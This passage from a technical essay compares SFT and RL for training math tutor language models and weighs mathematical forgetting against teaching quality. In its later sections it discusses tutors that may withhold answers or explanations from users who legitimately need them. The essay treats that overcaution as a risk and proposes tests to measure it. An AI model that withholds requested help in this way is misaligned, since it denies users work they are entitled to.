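| Multi-turn preference training | 86% | 0.62 | 37% |
| RL, λ = 0 | 86% | 0.65 | 39% |
| RL, λ = 0.75 | 79% | 0.64 | 48% |
| RL, λ = 1.25 | 83% | 0.67 | 57% |

The tutor with λ at 0.75 lost eight points, or about 105 of the 1,319 problems, which is far more than chance would explain and almost as much as the SFT tutor lost. The tutor trained with RL but no penalty lost almost nothing, perhaps because it wrote out solutions for the student throughout training. The tutor with λ at 1.25 lost less than the one with λ at 0.75, so a higher penalty doesn't always mean a larger loss.

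No RL version appears in both tables, and the two tests prompt the model differently. The first puts four solved problems before each GSM8K question. This difference may matter a lot, since SocraticLM scored 4.9 points below its base model on that test but 15 points below it on MathTutorBench (73% against 88%). Some of the apparent loss in mathematical ability may therefore be a habit of not writing out solutions, which a few examples can partly undo. The SFT model's loss was more consistent, at seven points on one test and ten on the other, so it probably lost some real ability as well.

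A tutor also has to judge the student's work, and the F1 column measures how well it does so. F1 combines the share of wrong solutions that the model catches with the share of its objections that are justified. Half of the solutions in this test contain a mistake, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 0.67. The untrained model's 0.63 is therefore unremarkable, but a very low score is a real problem. SFT reduced the score to 0.27, and SocraticLM scored 0.05 compared with 0.43 for its base, which means it almost never caught a mistake. SocraticLM had recognized 83% of wrong answers in its developers' own test, but that test only required it to reply as a tutor, while this one required a verdict. The RL tutors kept their ability to judge solutions. SFT did make the model slightly better at locating the first wrong step, raising that score from 0.39 to 0.45.

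Macina and colleagues report that Eduardo-27B's problem-solving accuracy on MathTutorBench did not change. This is a weak test for such a capable model, because the problems are easy and widely available online. The benchmark's developers call the problem-solving task saturated and contaminated, and keep it mainly to show how a model balances solving with teaching.

Eduardo's reward favors preserving its mathematical ability, because the tutor never receives the solution and a false statement fails the correctness gate. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of its factual accuracy over whole conversations fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5. On single replies, the rating hardly changed (4.12 to 4.15 on MathDial and 4.50 to 4.45 on Eedi). Eduardo's conversations are longer, which gives it more chances to make an error, and its private thinking in them fell from 427 tokens per reply to 57. The rating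 also covers whether the language suits the student, so the drop may not reflect worse mathematics.

### Solving and teaching across models

In MathTutorBench, Macina and colleagues describe subject expertise and teaching as a trade-off. They base this on a comparison of eight models, including ScienceTutor, which other researchers had trained on synthetic conversations about textbooks.

| Model | Solves the problem | Solves it after reading a student's wrong answer | Win rate over human teachers |
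|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 84% | 50% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 74% | 64% |
| ScienceTutor | 62% | 16% | 37% |
| SocraticLM | 73% | 23% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 49% | 6% |

The table shows no general trade-off between the share of problems a model solves and its win rate. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two is −0.06. The three Llama models differ by 31 points in the share solved but by only three in win rate. LearnLM solves the most problems and ties for the highest win rate.

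The best evidence for a trade-off comes from one comparison, between SocraticLM and its base model. Training raised the win rate from 6% to 39% but lowered the problem-solving score from 88% to 73%. The table leaves out LearnLM's base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so we can't tell whether LearnLM's problem-solving score of 94% is a gain or a loss.

In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with a newer benchmark of school mathematics. Leading models did very well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. This shows only that solving ability doesn't automatically produce good teaching, not that one comes at the expense of the other.

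The middle column may matter more to a student than the first, because a tutor has to work out the right answer in a conversation that already contains a wrong one. Llama 3.1 70B did this for only 19% of problems, although it could solve 91% without the conversation. SocraticLM's training lowered its base model's score on this task from 49% to 23%.

### Why learning from its own replies may change a model less

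SFT and RL both make good tutor replies more likely, but in SFT the replies come from a fixed set of examples, while in RL the model produces them during training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that this is why RL causes less forgetting. Most tasks have many good solutions, and some are much closer than others to what the model already does. RL can only reward replies that the model produces, so it tends to reach a nearby solution. SFT moves the model toward whichever solution the examples contain, however far away it is.

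They measure the distance between the trained model and the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, it is

KL = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y, π₀(y) is the original model's probability, and the sum covers all possible replies.

Suppose that before training, a model responds to the student who said 96 francs by giving the answer 75% of the time. Another 20% of the time it asks what 96 francs would be after the discount, and the remaining 5% of the time it asks for a diagram. Both questions are acceptable.

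| Reply | Before training | After RL | After SFT on examples that ask for a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the answer | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about 96 francs | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Asks for a diagram | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.39 | 3.00 |

Both trained tutors have stopped giving the answer, but SFT has moved the model more than twice as far from the original as RL has. Both questions earned the same reward, so RL kept them in their original proportions in this idealized case. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward that is either 0 or 1, RL reaches the solution closest to the original model among those that always earn the reward. TutorRL's reward takes many values, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

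Their experiments support the idea. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged, whereas SFT improved the new skill but weakened the old ones. In a much simpler experiment with images of digits, the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The divergence in the formula, which runs in the opposite direction, accounted for 93%. With the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

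The digits experiment also shows that imitation isn't harmful in itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original model's behavior, the model forgot even less than it did with RL. A developer could try something similar for tutoring by training on whichever of several good replies the model already assigns the highest probability.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, using Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. SFT still caused more forgetting than RL when it used correct answers that the original model had written before training, but forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, and Eduardo's training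 had no such penalty.

The SFT tutor in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' comparison resembles the first of these cases because it learned from accepted conversations that the team had generated in advance, so its losses fit the pattern. The tutor with λ at 0.75 fits less well, since it learned from its own latest conversations throughout training and still lost eight points on MathTutorBench.

Training a model to imitate tutoring dialogues may also cause an unusual amount of forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that even correct examples can cause forgetting if training also fits their style. Tutoring dialogues have a distinctive style, with short messages that end in a question and avoid the final answer, which is almost the opposite of a good response to a MATH500 problem.

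Less forgetting can mean slower learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares RL and SFT on science questions by looking at circuits, the groups of internal components that work together on a task. RL preserved more of the original circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly.

### The learning rate may matter as much

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, attribute much of the forgetting in SFT to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. This challenges the view that SFT causes forgetting because its examples come from outside the model. Developers usually choose the setting that scores highest on the new task, but accepting a slightly lower score can sometimes preserve a lot of the model's older ability. In one case, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored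 1 point lower on the new task and 9 points higher on older ones.

Joshi and colleagues also repeated one of Chen and colleagues' experiments and found an SFT setting that matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and concluded that the model then learned too little, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues combined a lower learning rate with a smaller batch size, so the model took more small steps.

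The source of the examples still mattered for one of the three tasks, questions from an American law exam. With settings chosen to balance learning and forgetting, SFT gained 23 points and lost 10 on older abilities. A method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 27 and lost 5.

This weakens the comparison in the TutorRL paper. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for RL, a fortyfold difference, and reported only one setting for SFT. Equal learning rates wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because the two methods calculate their updates differently. But a lower rate for SFT might have preserved much more of the model's mathematical ability. Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the damage appears on tasks where the model has to write out an answer, while multiple-choice scores stay fairly stable. The SFT tutor fits this pattern,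 scoring lower on MATH500 and higher on MMLU.

RL can also cause forgetting if it runs long enough. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens even when the set of problems stays the same. Once every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so that problem no longer affects training. The model may then slowly drift and lose the ability to solve it. TutorRL trained for about 300 updates and a typical Eduardo run lasted 100 steps, so the good results for RL come from fairly short training.

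The evidence favors TutorRL's method over one particular SFT run, but it doesn't show that tutors should always be trained with RL. A fairer comparison would try several learning rates for each method and test every resulting model on both tutoring and mathematics. This needn't take many tests, because Joshi and colleagues found that three, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine.

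### When a student needs an explanation

A tutor can retain all of its mathematical ability and still withhold explanations from a student who needs them. This may partly explain LearnLM's small gain in TutorRL's test, and one expert who tried LearnLM found it too reticent. The risk depends on who decides when the tutor can explain and whether a teacher can change that decision.

The teacher or developer decides how LearnLM tutors, because Gemini gives a system instruction priority over anything the user writes later, according to *LearnLM*. A teacher who writes "do not give away the answer" can therefore expect the model to hold firm, as developers had asked, even when a student begs for the price of the jacket. If the teacher instead writes "after three failed attempts, explain the method", a student who has tried 96, 95 and 98 francs should get an explanation. But if the teacher writes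 a strict rule and forgets that exception, the student stays stuck.

Eduardo's developers made the decision during training. The gates leave some room for explanation, and the tutor's prompt lets it demonstrate the idea on a different example if the student can't attempt the problem at all. Even so, Eduardo seems to explain little, since explaining or solving together made up 4% of its moves on TutorMoments.

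Eduardo's high scaffolding score on that benchmark suggests that it supports struggling students well. But three replies are too few to show what happens when a student still doesn't understand after many hints.

Fixed behavior suits a school that wants the same firm tutor in every class, because nobody has to write a good instruction and a vague one should do little harm. It is less suitable for a teacher who wants beginners to study worked examples first, as Clark, Kirschner and Sweller would recommend. Even a detailed rubric hardly changed Eduardo's mix of tutoring moves. But the rubric mostly described what Eduardo already did, so Eduardo might still respond to an instruction to explain more.

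LearnLM may also be less flexible than its design suggests. On MathTutorBench, the detailed tutoring rules raised its win rate only from 64% to 68%, a much smaller improvement than GPT-4o-mini's. Macina and colleagues interpret this as a sign of limited ability to follow teaching instructions. But LearnLM was already guiding students under the brief request, so the rules had less to change. In Google's own evaluation, where every scenario had its own instruction, experts preferred LearnLM's instruction following to the other models'.

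A better test would give a tutor the same conversation under two opposite instructions, one to teach only by asking questions and one to correct mistakes with a short explanation. The share of conversations in which the reply changes to match the instructions would measure how much control the teacher has.

### When a user wants an answer

The shopper who asks for the original price should just get the answer, "100 francs". LearnLM will probably give it, because co-training made its tutoring depend on a system instruction. A teacher could also get an answer key from the same model by removing the instruction.

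Eduardo's training provides no such contrast. Every conversation began with the same tutoring prompt, with only the problem changed, so the model never had to learn when not to tutor. Its reward didn't train it either to withhold answers from shoppers or to keep answering them. Macina and colleagues say that the behavior is "internalized in the weights", but their evidence comes from tests in which even the plain prompt asked for tutoring, so it is still unknown how Eduardo responds without a tutoring prompt.

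The problem-solving scores offer indirect reassurance that tutors of this kind still give answers when the task is to solve a problem. The TutorRL version with λ at 0.75 scored 79% on GSM8K, whereas a model that replied to every problem with a guiding question would score close to zero. But a benchmark prompt makes the task clear. The shopper's message looks much more like something a student would send to a tutor, so the model could easily mistake it for a student's.

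General knowledge tests are even less useful here. MMLU only requires a model to choose one of four options, so a model could keep its score after tutor training and still respond to a request for a recipe or an email by asking what the user has tried so far.

The TutorRL, Eduardo and LearnLM papers report no tests of ordinary requests outside tutoring. All 49 scenarios in Google's 2024 evaluation involve a learner and a tutoring instruction. Gemini 2.5 includes LearnLM's capabilities, and its very large general audience would probably have noticed if it had started tutoring everyone. A small loss of helpfulness would be much harder to notice among the other changes between versions.

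This drawback matters less for an app that only offers tutoring, since the shopper can use another chatbot. But students using a tutoring app also ask questions that don't need a lesson, such as what "discount" means. A tutor that turns every such question into an exercise would waste their time and might discourage them from asking.

A developer could measure the loss in general helpfulness fairly easily by sending a few hundred ordinary requests, including some that resemble homework, to the trained tutor and its base model. Both models would answer each request once with no system instruction, once with a general assistant's instruction and once with a tutoring instruction. People who didn't know which model wrote each reply would record whether the reply gave the user what they asked for and whether it included an unnecessary question. A tutor that switches its behavior properly should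 match its base model except under the tutoring instruction.

The same test should include harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included safety tests because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety behavior, and many of a tutor's users are children.
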